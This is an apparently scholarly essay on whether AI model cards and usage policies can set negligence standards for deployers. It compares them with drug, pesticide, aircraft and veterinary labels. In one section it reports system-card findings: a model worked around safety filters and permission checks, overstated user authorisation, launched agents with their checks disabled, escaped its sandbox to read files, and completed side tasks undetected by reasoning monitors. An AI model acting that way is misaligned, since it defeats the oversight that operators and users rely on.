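Under the 2025 guidance, a company may send doctors journal articles, clinical guidelines or textbook material about an unapproved use, and the FDA will not treat that alone as evidence of a new intended use. The studies must be scientifically sound. The company should also state that the FDA has not approved the use, supply the current label, disclose serious risks and identify any contributors it paid. It should keep this material apart from its advertising, and the FDA strongly recommends using a separate part of the booth at trade exhibitions.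 The guidance is non-binding, and as of March 2026 the FDA still marked it "not for current implementation" while the White House budget office considered its paperwork requirements.

No comparable approval process limits an AI developer's sales staff to the uses listed on a model card. A court that gave weight to a developer's statement of intended use would do well to look at its advertising too, as the FDA does. Otherwise, a developer could sell a model for one purpose and then cite its own documents to blame the customers who bought it for that purpose.

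### Why labels lag behind practice

A drug's label lists only the uses that somebody has paid to prove. To add a use, a company normally has to run clinical trials and submit the results to the FDA. While it holds a patent, additional sales may repay the cost. Once the patent expires, other manufacturers can sell cheap copies, and pharmacists will often fill prescriptions for the new use with one of them. Competitors would then profit from trials they didn't pay for, so the trials may never happen unless a public body pays for them. For example, doctors now widely prescribe trazodone, an old antidepressant, for sleep, although that use is not on its label.

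A company can also leave the approved uses on its label unchanged while an off-label use becomes routine. In 2021 the FDA clarified that a company's knowledge that doctors prescribe its drug for an unapproved use does not by itself make that use an intended one. The company must still update the label when new information makes the label inaccurate or misleading. So it has a stronger duty to add newly discovered dangers than newly discovered benefits.

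Some gaps have causes other than patents. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* points out that researchers historically kept children and pregnant women out of randomised trials for safety reasons. Doctors who treat these patients therefore often have to prescribe off-label. The same paper cites Berger and colleagues, who found that off-label use made up as much as 43% of a new drug's prescriptions within six months of approval. Patents still have years to run at that stage, so doctors must be finding uses faster than anyone could test them.

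A label's silence about a use is poor evidence of danger, because it often means only that nobody has submitted proof for that use. An express warning, like the one on terbutaline, is stronger evidence. Deployers can depart from AI documents in the same two ways. They may use a model for something the developer never listed, or drop a precaution the developer wrote down. The argument for presuming negligence is much weaker when the use is merely unlisted, since the developer may never have considered it.

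### How much prescribing is off-label

The most widely quoted estimate is that 21% of prescriptions are off-label. It comes from a 2006 paper by Radley and colleagues, who used a 2001 survey of office-based doctors covering 160 common drugs. According to the summary in *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing*, 73% of those off-label prescriptions lacked scientific support. The rate varies greatly between specialties. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites estimates of 50% to 75% for cancer therapies, and a large outpatient study in which 62% of children's visits resulted in an off-label prescription.

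*Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025) provides newer American figures. Blankart and Lichtenberg matched about 1.6 million prescriptions from a national household survey, covering 2016 to 2021, against a database of approved uses. They found that 25% of prescriptions were for drugs not approved for any of the patient's recorded conditions, and 44% were for drugs not approved for the specific condition linked to the prescription. Whether a doctor followed the label can therefore depend on which of the patient's conditions are counted.

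Their results also complicate the patent explanation. Drugs approved before 1979 had the highest off-label rate, at 33%, which fits the idea that nobody pays to update old labels. But drugs approved between 1979 and 1991 had the lowest, at 16%, although nearly all their original patents must have expired too. The rate for drugs approved from 1998 onwards was 26%. Expired patents probably keep some labels out of date, but they cannot be the main influence on how often doctors prescribe off-label.

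Blankart and Lichtenberg classed 54% of all prescriptions as contraindicated. The rate was higher for on-label prescriptions (56%) than for off-label ones (49%), and only a third of prescriptions were both on-label and free of contraindications. If these figures are right, a rule that presumed negligence from any conflict with a label would apply to most American prescriptions.

The figures are probably too high for that purpose. The researchers matched drugs to diseases by broad diagnostic codes, which can lump together mild and severe forms of an illness, and they counted a prescription as contraindicated if any of the patient's recorded conditions was on the drug's list. The list for omeprazole, a common stomach medicine, had seventeen entries. A doctor treating the patient may know that an entry doesn't apply. This is still a problem for Louisiana's approach, which lets a clear enough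 contraindication prove a breach without an expert, because somebody has to decide whether the contraindication applies to the patient.

### Adverse events on and off the label

Departures from a label could be common and still be careless. The best test of this is *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (2016), a Quebec study by Eguale and colleagues that separated off-label prescriptions by the strength of the evidence behind them. Primary care doctors in the study used an electronic record where they could note why they had prescribed each drug and how the treatment turned out. The researchers followed 46,021 adult patients and 151,305 new prescriptions, written from 2005 to 2009, until the patient stopped taking the drug or follow-up ended in December 2010.

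Healio (2015), a medical news site, reports that doctors wrote 17,847 (11.8%) of the prescriptions studied off-label, and that 80.9% of those lacked strong scientific evidence. The researchers identified 3,484 adverse events from cases where a patient stopped a drug because of its ill effects.

| Type of use | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Risk relative to on-label use (95% confidence interval) |
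|---|---|---|
| On-label | 12.5 | 1 |
| Off-label with strong evidence | 13.2 | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.38) |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37 to 1.72) |
| All off-label | 19.7 | 1.44 (1.30 to 1.60) |

The relative risks account for other differences between the patients and drugs. The 13.2 in the second row comes from a news report by MDedge. It equals the rate for the whole study, but it is also close to what the other figures imply. On-label treatment produced roughly one adverse event for every 800 months that patients spent on a drug, compared with one for every 460 months of off-label treatment without strong evidence.

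Off-label treatment with strong evidence was about as safe as on-label treatment, as far as the study could tell. The confidence interval allows for a risk up to 38% higher, so the result does not establish that the two are equally safe. The extra risk was clearly concentrated in off-label prescriptions that lacked strong evidence. Departing from the label was a warning sign mainly because most off-label prescriptions lacked that evidence.

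Four in five off-label prescriptions lacked strong evidence, so it seems reasonable to ask a doctor whose off-label prescription has injured someone what she was relying on. This gives some support to the Minnesota rule, but much less to a rule that treats the departure itself as the fault. A doctor may lack strong evidence without being careless, for example when treating a child with a rare disease for which no drug is approved. For a business using AI, the nearest equivalent to strong evidence would be a proper trial of its own arrangement, such as a clinic network's comparison of a model's replies with a nurse's corrections.

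The study also shows that a label is a poor guide to where harm will occur. By the rates in the table, only about one adverse event in seven came from off-label use, because on-label use was so much more common. Other factors mattered more than the label. Patients on five to seven drugs had more than three times the risk, and those taking anti-infective drugs had more than six times. A court that looked only for departures from the label would find none in most cases of harm, though many of those cases involved no negligence by anyone.

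The study has limits as evidence about law. It did not randomly assign patients to off-label treatment, and doctors may turn to such treatment when a patient is sicker or has already reacted badly to approved drugs. Statistical adjustment can remove only some of that difference. The study counted drugs that patients stopped because of ill effects, so it missed patients who took a harmless but ineffective drug and lost the chance of a better one. It also measured harm, whereas a court has to decide whether the doctor took reasonable care.

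Smaller studies do not always find the same overall gap. *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders* covered 230 children at an Italian hospital and found adverse reactions after 13.0% of off-label prescriptions and 13.4% of on-label ones. Children who took two or three off-label drugs had much higher odds of a reaction, but that may reflect the number of drugs or the severity of the illness, and the estimate for three drugs was very imprecise.

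### Pesticides

By contrast, the U.S. Code makes it unlawful for any person "to use any registered pesticide in a manner inconsistent with its labeling". The rule applies to homeowners as well as commercial farms. A label's directions can cover how much pesticide to apply and where, how to mix, store and dispose of it, and how long workers must stay out of a treated field.

The prohibition sounds absolute, but the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for pesticide law exclude several departures from it. Unless the label specifically forbids it, a user may:

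- apply less than the stated dose, at a lower concentration or less often
- treat a pest that the label does not name, provided the crop, animal or site is one that it does name
- use a method of application that the label does not mention
- mix the pesticide with fertiliser

The statute also exempts uses under certain other provisions, such as those for experimental permits and emergency exemptions, and any use that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finds consistent with the law's purposes.

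If a pesticide label allows two pints an acre on apple trees against aphids, a grower may use one pint or spray the same trees for mites, but she may not use three pints or spray her pears. Congress has decided when users may depart from the label on their own judgment, and in general they may do less than it says but not more. Minnesota's judges had no such guide in *Lhotka*, where they disagreed about whether a warning against injecting a sedative was relevant to a patient who swallowed it.

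The law also sets strict requirements for the label, so users who must obey it can expect it to be good enough to follow. The EPA registers each pesticide based on the manufacturer's claims and proposed directions, and the manufacturer may not make substantially different claims when selling it. The label must contain directions and warnings adequate to protect health and the environment. Required wording must be prominent, and written so that an ordinary person is likely to read and understand it. The government can have a pesticide seized if it causes unreasonable harm even when people follow the label.

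An injured neighbour may also be able to argue negligence per se, because Congress has made compliance with the label a legal duty. Congress has never done the same for usage policies.

### Aircraft

Pilots also have to follow a manufacturer's text. Section 91.9 of the federal aviation regulations prohibits flying a civil aircraft without complying with the operating limitations in its approved flight manual. These include the maximum weight, the range of safe speeds and the kinds of flying for which the aircraft is certified. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves these limits when it certifies the design.

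Section 91.9 covers only the operating limitations in a flight manual, which also contains other material. A pilot who ignores a suggestion about saving fuel has not violated the section, although she might break another rule if she runs out of fuel. The same distinction would be useful in AI documents, where laboratory test results, advice and firm restrictions can be hard to tell apart. A developer that wanted courts to enforce parts of its documents could start by marking which statements it meant as limits.

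The exceptions for aircraft are also written down. In an emergency that requires immediate action, a pilot may depart from the flight rules as far as the emergency requires, and must send the FAA a written report if the agency asks for one. An operator can also apply to the FAA in advance for a special flight permit, for example to take off above the aircraft's maximum certified weight with enough fuel for a long ocean crossing.

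Like Minnesota's treatment of doctors, the emergency rule lets a professional depart from the text but requires them to account for it afterwards. A pilot must point to an emergency, while Minnesota left open which reasons a doctor may give. This gives doctors more latitude, but neither side can be sure in advance what a jury will accept.

### Animal medicines

The rules for vets fall between those for doctors and those for farmers. A vet may use an approved drug in a way its label does not cover, which regulators call extra-label use, but only under conditions set by the food and drug statute and part 530 of the FDA's regulations. The vet must have a genuine relationship with the animal and its owner. The animal's health must be under threat, so a farmer cannot use this route to make healthy cattle grow faster. In general, the vet must also have found that no approved animal drug would work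 if used as labelled.

The conditions are stricter for animals that people will eat. The vet must set a longer period between treatment and slaughter, based on scientific information, and ensure that the farmer can identify the treated animals. The FDA also bans extra-label use of some drugs in these animals, including chloramphenicol, which Parke Davis sold as chloromycetin. A vet today cannot give it to a dairy cow at all, although Helen Mulder's doctor could lawfully prescribe it repeatedly for an ear infection and argue about his reasons later.

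The ban protects people who might eat traces of the drug without knowing it. A human patient can ask what she is taking and refuse it, although many patients cannot judge the answer. The veterinary rules suggest that the law allows less room for professional judgment when the risk falls on third parties.

### What the binding rules have in common

| Text | Who approves it | Effect of a departure | Permitted departures |
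|---|---|---|---|
| Label of a human medicine | FDA | Usually lawful; possible evidence of malpractice | Left to the doctor's judgment, with rare exceptions such as human growth hormone |
| Pesticide label | EPA | Unlawful | Listed in the statute |
| Aircraft operating limitations | FAA | Unlawful | Emergencies and special permits |
| Label of an animal medicine | FDA | Unlawful unless the vet meets the conditions | Set out in the statute and regulations |
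| AI usage policy | Usually nobody outside the developer | Breach of contract | Whatever the developer allows |

In each field where the text binds the user, a public agency has approved it. The agency can refuse a label that is too vague or resist one that is stricter than the evidence warrants. Approval alone does not make a text binding, as the first row shows, but it is hard to find an established safety regime in which users must obey whatever a private supplier writes. The AI proposal is milder because a deployer could still explain why it departed from the text, but it would attach a legal penalty to text that the supplier alone decides.

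The binding texts also cover a manageable number of uses. A pesticide label can list the crops, and an aircraft manual can state a maximum weight, because the EPA and the FAA know roughly what people do with pesticides and aircraft. A general-purpose language model may both answer patients' messages and draft leases, and no developer can set tested limits for everything customers might do with it. A developer could set them for a narrow use, such as answering patients' messages, and the case for binding deployers to those limits would be stronger there.

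In all three fields, someone other than the user bears much of the risk. Pesticides drift onto neighbours' land, aircraft carry passengers who never see the manual, and drug residues reach people who buy meat. This favours the proposal, because it is a good reason not to leave everything to the user's discretion. The woman who wrote to the clinic at one in the morning was in the same position, since she had no say in whether a nurse would read the reply and no way of knowing that the developer required one to.

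But rules that bind users also need written exceptions, because even a sensible precaution will sometimes produce the wrong result. Suppose the clinic network had kept its nurse, but she was busy with another patient when the woman's message arrived. This time the model recognised possible internal bleeding and drafted a reply telling the woman to call an ambulance. Under a strict reading of the review rule, the network would have to hold the reply until the nurse had reviewed it, even though the woman needed it urgently.

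## Whether AI documents are fit to judge deployers by

Where the law permits, Anthropic's usage policy lets a business act without human review on a recommendation "wholly favorable to the individual" in four situations, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. None of the four covers an urgent warning to a patient, so a clinic cannot rely on these exceptions to send a warning that the model drafts while the nurse is busy.

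Anthropic may have considered emergencies and decided against an exception, or nobody there may have thought of them. The missing exception would matter little in an ordinary supplier's terms, but a text that can raise a presumption of negligence has to be good enough to judge people by. Drug labels are the obvious comparison.

### Drug labels and AI documents compared

FDA's *Requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug* (2006) set the present layout of American drug labels. The current text, under the same title in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires seventeen numbered sections in a fixed order. Contraindications are always in section 4, and warnings and precautions in section 5. A company may leave out only what clearly does not apply. Doctors therefore know where to look for a contraindication and can learn something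 from not finding one.

The rule also bars the company from writing the label in a promotional tone, or from even implying a use without adequate evidence of safety and substantial evidence of effectiveness. The company must rely on human data wherever possible, and if a conclusion needed for safe use comes from animal studies, it must say so.

Anthropic's documents look quite different on most of these points. The comparison below uses its current usage policy and its 1 September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

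| | Prescription drug label | System card | Usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the text | FDA | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Headings | Regulations fix them and their order | Anthropic chooses them | Anthropic chooses them |
| Evidence behind a statement | Substantial evidence of effectiveness for every use | Test results, mostly from Anthropic's own staff | No evidence given for individual rules |
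| Updates | Compulsory when new information makes the label inaccurate or misleading | Dated corrections, and a new card for a new model | Anthropic promises to update it as risks evolve |
| Uses covered | The uses that the FDA has approved | No section on intended use | Everything that the policy does not prohibit |

Version control deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a court needs the text that was in force on the day of the injury. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), a drug company must list recent major changes at the front of the label, with the month and year of each, and keep them there for at least a year. Anthropic does reasonably well here too. It still publishes its usage policy of June 2024, with a notice that a newer version has replaced it. It has also openly corrected small mistakes in its system cards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5,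 an earlier model, came out on 9 June and had a list of corrections two days later, including corrections to charts that had carried the wrong model's name. Anthropic took only a day to remove a quotation from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that had come from another model.

Changes in the model itself are harder to deal with. A drug's label describes the same chemical for decades, but Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten weeks after the card for Fable 5.1. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide for developers, says the model "behaves differently from earlier models in a few ways" and gives advice on instructions written for those models. Suppose the clinic network had compared Fable 5.1's replies with its nurse's corrections and found almost no difference. That comparison would be good evidence in its defence, but much weaker evidence if the network had switched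 to Fable 5.2 before the patient wrote.

The rules can also change. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* said that the high-risk requirements applied only to "consumer-facing" outputs, not to dealings between businesses. The current policy applies them to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation, and its list of high-risk areas includes evaluating a worker's performance. An employer that used Claude to rate its own staff could have argued in 2025 that the requirements didn't cover it, but could hardly do so now.

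### One card and one policy under the Minnesota test

The 1970 Minnesota rule applied where a manufacturer's recommendations covered the conditions of use, the purposes, the precautions and the dangers. The September card and the current policy contain plenty of text to test against that rule, since the card alone is more than 200 pages long. The September card is no longer the newest, but the contents list in Mowshowitz's review of the Fable 5.2 card shows the same main chapters in the same order.

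The table uses phrases from both documents. The documents contain so little about purposes that it also includes one phrase from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2.

| Element | Phrase | Could a deployer breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | A reviewer needs "the authority to change or modify" the recommendation (policy) | Yes |
| Conditions | A chatbot must disclose that it is AI "at the beginning of each chat session or in the product interface" (policy) | Yes |
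| Purposes | "designed to tackle the most daunting technical challenges" (announcement) | No |
| Purposes | "may not be suitable for all use cases" (policy) | No, since it names no unsuitable use |
| Precautions | A qualified person "must meaningfully review" the recommendation (policy) | Yes if nobody reviews it; doubtful if the review is quick |
| Precautions | Someone must be able to watch a dangerous machine and "stop it at any time" (policy) | Yes |
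| Precautions | Users "should assess and understand" what could go wrong with hardware (policy) | Only by doing nothing at all |
| Dangers | "Output quality varies by language" (card) | No |
| Dangers | "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models" (card) | No |

Almost every term that a deployer could breach is in the usage policy, while the most informative statements about danger are in the system card. Parke Davis's warning linked its instruction to the danger, so a court could see that the blood tests were meant to catch bone marrow damage. Anthropic's documents seldom make that connection. For example, the usage policy does not tie human review to any particular failure of the model.

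According to the card's summary, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions from memory less often than Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. A clinic would want to know that, because a patient may be safer with a model that declines to answer when it might be wrong. The summary reports the result but doesn't tell deployers what to do about it. A document written like a drug label would probably add an instruction, such as not to let the model answer questions about drug interactions without a reference source.

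The policy's practical directions are also incomplete. The prompting guide covers matters such as what to do when the model stops before finishing a task, or when a person has to approve each step. Rules for products that serve children are in a separate support article. A plaintiff's lawyers could assemble something like a package insert from all of these, but they would be doing so after the injury.

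Some of the policy's text would be dangerous if a court applied it literally. Under the heading on disinformation, Anthropic prohibits using Claude to create "false or misleading information related to medical, health, or science issues". The sentence does not require intent. The clinic's reply about indigestion was misleading medical information, and would have been even if a nurse had read and approved it. If breaching this sentence raised a presumption of negligence, nearly every medical error by the model would raise one. A sensible judge would take "disinformation" in the heading to mean deliberate falsehood. Minnesota's later requirement that recommendations be "clear and explicit" would also exclude the sentence, and that requirement seems indispensable for documents written like this.

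### What "intended use" means for a general-purpose model

The toxicity scorer in Mitchell and colleagues' sample model card had one task, so they could name its intended users and the task it should not perform alone. A model that writes software, explains contracts and answers patients' questions has no such single task. Anthropic's card refers readers to the usage policy, whose rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business".

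The usage policy permits any use it does not mention, whether or not anybody has tested it, whereas a use missing from a drug label is considered unproven. If a museum has Claude write the captions for an exhibition, no document names that use, but the museum is not departing from any document either. This makes NTIA's distinction between on-label and off-label uses very hard to apply.

Anthropic does not endorse a use by naming it in the policy. It lists interpreting a patient's symptoms because errors have serious consequences, and never suggests there that Claude is good at it. The card does contain some evidence on the subject, including tests on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, and about two pages of results from HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, two standard sets of health questions. A good average score on such questions is encouraging, but it does not establish that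 the model can safely answer this network's patients at night with nobody checking.

On a drug label, the statement of use has to be much narrower and must include major limitations, such as a lack of effect in some groups of patients. The FDA has issued draft guidance on when companies should add these limitations. A comparable statement for the clinic might be "for answering non-urgent messages in English from adults who are not taking blood thinners". Nobody could honestly write that without testing the model on such messages, and Anthropic may not be the right company to do it. A firm that builds a patient-messaging product on Claude and sells it to clinics knows far more about the setting, so its documents could be a better source of intended uses than Anthropic's.

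A deployer of a general-purpose model can therefore rarely be faulted merely for choosing an unlisted use, because the developer has described the model's purpose so broadly that almost any lawful business falls within it. A plaintiff can realistically prove only that the deployer dropped a stated precaution or did something the policy forbids, and the policy's prohibitions are of different kinds.

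### Bans and tested limits

Anthropic groups its universal prohibitions under fifteen headings. Many concern obvious wrongs such as fraud and weapons. Others protect the company's own interests, including a ban on using Claude's outputs to train another AI model without permission. Anthropic also forbids erotic chats and "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". It may have good reasons for both rules, probably including its reputation, but a deployer can't infer from either that the model does something badly.

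A limit found by testing gives a deployer information about risk. If a developer tested a model on messages about bleeding and found its error rate too high for replies to be sent unchecked, a clinic that sent them unchecked would be ignoring that information. But a clinic that breached a usage policy's ban on erotic chats would be breaking a promise to its supplier, which has no bearing on whether it took care of its patients' health.

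The requirement that the harm match the precaution already settles the easy cases. The ban on law enforcement uses is harder. Anthropic prohibits customers from using Claude to "make or suggest decisions" in criminal justice, including whom to arrest and how to sentence them. A police force could clearly breach that ban, and someone wrongly arrested on the model's advice would be the kind of person it seems meant to protect. But the policy includes no reason for the ban. Anthropic may have been concerned about errors, civil liberties, or bad publicity.

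The policy also lets Anthropic agree different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Two agencies could therefore use the same model for the same purpose, with the same error rate, and only one would be in breach. A drug contraindicated for patients with kidney disease, by contrast, harms them whatever contract the hospital has signed. Anthropic could fairly answer that the special contract may require extra safeguards that reduce the risk. If so, the plaintiff would do better to prove that the police force lacked those safeguards than to rely on the ban.

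The system card does not supply the missing reasons, at least not in the way a label's clinical studies section does. Many of its safety tests measure how the model handles requests in areas the usage policy covers. A good result means the model usually refuses what Anthropic has forbidden, but it is not evidence that Anthropic forbade the right things or that the uses it allows are safe.

### Failures that a deployer could not find alone

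These documents are still useful, especially the system card, which describes problems a deployer might not find itself. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started other AI agents with their permission checks turned off. These behaviours appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored outputs. A clinic network that handled a hundred messages a night would need more than three months to produce 10,000 outputs, and its staff might not recognise the problem. The finding would matter a great deal to a network that planned to let the model change appointments or patient records by itself.

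Other findings in the card would be just as hard for a customer to make. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. The model was also unusually good at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A deployer who planned to catch errors by reading that reasoning has grounds to add another check.

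Anthropic is sometimes careful about what its tests can prove. In one test, the model ran influence campaigns against simulated people, and a version without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of concern. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were not human. This caution is close to what the drug rule requires for conclusions from animal data, although that rule does not apply to Anthropic.

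These disclosures are also more credible than the warning about polypropylene implants that a federal court dismissed as self-interested. A company gains little in sales by reporting that its new model is less honest under pressure than its recent models, but it gains some legal protection, because a customer who has read about a failure cannot easily claim later that the company didn't disclose it.

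The results still need some interpretation. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It ran some on Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards, and some on Fable 5.1, which most customers use, and it identifies the model in each case. It found that the model handled harmful requests better in Anthropic's own app, where standing safety instructions precede every conversation. A clinic that builds its own service has to write its own instructions, so it should not assume it will get the same results.

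The system card is therefore more useful as proof of what a deployer could have known than as a statement of what it should have done. In negligence cases, courts consider whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the risk, and a business will struggle to call a failure unforeseeable if the developer had published it two months earlier. An expert would still have to explain what precaution the deployer should have taken. Using the card to show that a risk was foreseeable is a smaller role than the proposal intends, but the card's text can support it.

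### Audits of the wider field

Few models come with close to 200 pages of documentation. Early audits of Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share AI models for others to download, had discouraging results. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) compared model cards from Hugging Face and other sources with the 2018 proposal. They found that most development teams used the name "model card" but did not provide documentation that would let anyone judge whether to use the model.

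*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) covers all 55,280 models on the site on 4 July 2022. About 60% had no card. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 378 cards. About half (52.4%) had a section on intended use, but the researchers recorded that section as empty in 31%. If both figures are shares of the whole sample, only about one card in five said anything under that heading. One card (0.3%) had a section on caveats and recommendations, where a deployer would look for precautions.

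*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest audit, used software to search 32,111 model cards from October 2022 for the standard sections. Developers had filled in the training section in 74.3% of cards, but the limitations section in only 17.4% and the evaluation section in only 15.4%. Among the hundred most downloaded models, the figures were 39% for limitations and 47% for evaluation.

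Among the top hundred, 89.2% of the completed limitations sections contained a disclaimer. Some disclaimers were fairly precise, such as a warning not to treat a medical model as a diagnostic tool. Others said that the model was "not intended for production", meaning for use in a working product. If departing from that statement raised a presumption of negligence, every business that used the model in a product would have to rebut that presumption, however careful it had been.

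Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding model cards affects downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the team compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose moderately after the cards were added. Each card took about 40 minutes on average. Decent documentation therefore takes little time to write and may attract users, but nobody can run a serious safety test in 40 minutes, so a well-written card can have very little evidence behind it.

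These audits describe the site as it was in 2022, before general-purpose chatbots were in wide use. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, looked at the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Open-weight models have trained parameters that anyone can download and run. All but two of the 500 had a card, and 75.2% had some specific safety information. This is probably a great improvement, but the comparison isn't exact, because the older audits also counted obscure models, and even in 2022 the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

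The content has improved less. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often relied on general disclaimers, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests, the failures or the conditions that produced them. They called such claims "non-operational" because readers cannot act on them. A model's popularity, measured by downloads, explained less than 1% of the variation in how much governance documentation it had, while the identity of its developer mattered a good deal.

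The largest companies vary just as widely. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an academic scoring exercise, gave 13 companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Stanford University (2025) reports that the top group scored around 75, the middle around 35 and the bottom around 15, with IBM in first place. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

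Part of the fall in scores is due to changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several old ones stricter. It also rewards disclosures that a clinic manager mostly doesn't need, such as those about training data and economic impact, so a low score does not prove that a company's warnings are poor. The spread between companies is more relevant, and the paper attributes it mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.

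If that is right, the proposed presumption would treat similar deployers differently for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Two clinic networks might drop their night nurses in the same week. The network whose AI developer requires human review would have to justify its decision, while a patient suing the network whose developer warned only that outputs may contain errors would have to find an expert. The Illinois neomycin case had the same defect, but there the warning at least depended on which product the pharmacist happened to stock. A business can choose its AI developer, and its lawyers might advise it to choose one that publishes fewer requirements.

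Deployers of open-weight models may also never have agreed to a usage policy or even seen one. Only 21.2% of the models Chae and colleagues studied had a usage policy that the card mentioned. More than 60% came with permissive open-source licences, which let people use the model for practically anything. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but neither their cards nor their licences refer to it. American courts are generally reluctant to enforce terms that a user had no real notice of. Chae and colleagues also doubt that a separate policy can override a licence that grants broad rights without conditions.

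A business that used Qwen for something the policy forbids could therefore point to a licence from the same developer that allowed that use. The licence would not be a defence to an injured person's negligence claim, since she never agreed to it and her claim does not depend on it. But it would make it very hard for her to show that the business had gone against the developer's instructions.

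## Developers' terms and instructions in technology lawsuits

American courts have seen very few AI usage policies, but they have decades of experience with engineering standards, most of which are also private documents without the force of law. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) reviewed 107 reported cases in which such standards mattered, involving products from ladders to bicycle helmets. They found that complying with a standard is "almost never conclusive" and that failing to comply is "rarely sufficient by itself".

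Most of the exceptions they describe depend on legislation or regulation, such as a statute that presumes a product safe if it meets federal standards. Otherwise, judges mainly ask whether a standard will help the jury or mislead it. They look at who wrote the standard, whether it was meant for this defendant and this risk, and when it appeared. They are generally wary of using a later standard to prove what people knew earlier, but more willing to accept it as evidence that a precaution was feasible. A system card published in November would therefore be poor evidence of what a clinic should have known in October, though it might help to show that a safeguard was feasible.

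Hurwitz and Lu describe model cards and system cards as "quasi-standard forms", less mature than the documents that standards committees produce. They expect courts to trust a stable, tested standard more than one that looks like advocacy. They think rules on human oversight will come up mostly in negligence claims, where courts will probably treat them like a company's internal policies, as relevant but not decisive. For package inserts, this weight is called "some evidence", and it is much weaker than a presumption.

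The survey is only indirect evidence about the AI proposal, because many of its cases concern standards that a manufacturer met or failed to meet, whereas the proposal concerns instructions that a supplier gives to a business customer. Hurwitz and Lu also say that their sample is not comprehensive. They used ChatGPT to look for patterns in their case summaries and to draft the survey, which they then revised. They asked ChatGPT to check for invented cases and quotations, but at least one wrong citation survived. They cite *Eastman v. Stanley Works* (2009), from the Ohio Court of Appeals, as *Whyte v. Stanley Works* (2003). (*Whyte v. Stanley Black & Decker* (2021), in a Pennsylvania federal court, is a separate case.) Their main finding does not depend on that citation and agrees with *The T.J. Hooper* and most of the package-insert decisions.

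### Advice that jurors might mistake for law

The Ohio case does support the point it is cited for. Shawn Eastman, a carpenter, was breaking a metal strap with the claw of a Stanley hammer when the claw snapped off and blinded him in his left eye. Stanley argued that Eastman had misused the hammer, weakening it by regularly using it on concrete nails. The company wanted to question his expert about an American Society of Mechanical Engineers rule that nail hammers "shall not be used" on masonry nails.

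The trial judge refused, because engineers had written the rule for engineers and it did not bind Eastman. The appeal court agreed. Stanley said it only wanted to show which uses it could have foreseen, but the court thought jurors would conclude that the rule governed Eastman's own conduct. Hurwitz and Lu worry more generally that a jury may treat voluntary advice to users as law.

A deployer has less reason to complain of this than Eastman did, because a clinic network accepts the usage policy when it signs up, while Eastman had never accepted the engineers' rule. But jurors could still make a related mistake and assume that a network that broke its promise to the developer must also have been careless towards its patient. A judge who admitted the policy as evidence would need to explain the difference to them.

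Some scholars would give private standards more weight than courts now do. Gary Marchant's *Swords and Shields*, discussed on Jotwell, where law professors review new scholarship, argues that complying with well-recognised standards should partly protect manufacturers of self-driving cars, and that noncompliance should suggest unreasonable conduct. The AI proposal is similar, but Marchant has in mind standards from bodies such as SAE and ISO, whereas a usage policy comes from one company that is also a party to the contract.

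The effect of a developer's terms also depends on who cites them and against whom. A developer may cite them against an injured user, or an injured outsider may cite them against a deployer. A licence may divide responsibility between developer and deployer before anyone is hurt.

### A user who broke the terms

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025. According to their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), he had started using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for help with schoolwork.

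OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the harm resulted from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Lawler (2025) reports in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* that the company cited terms that prohibit teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. The terms also prohibit bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards or using it for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than a hundred times to seek help. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as the company had programmed it to behave.

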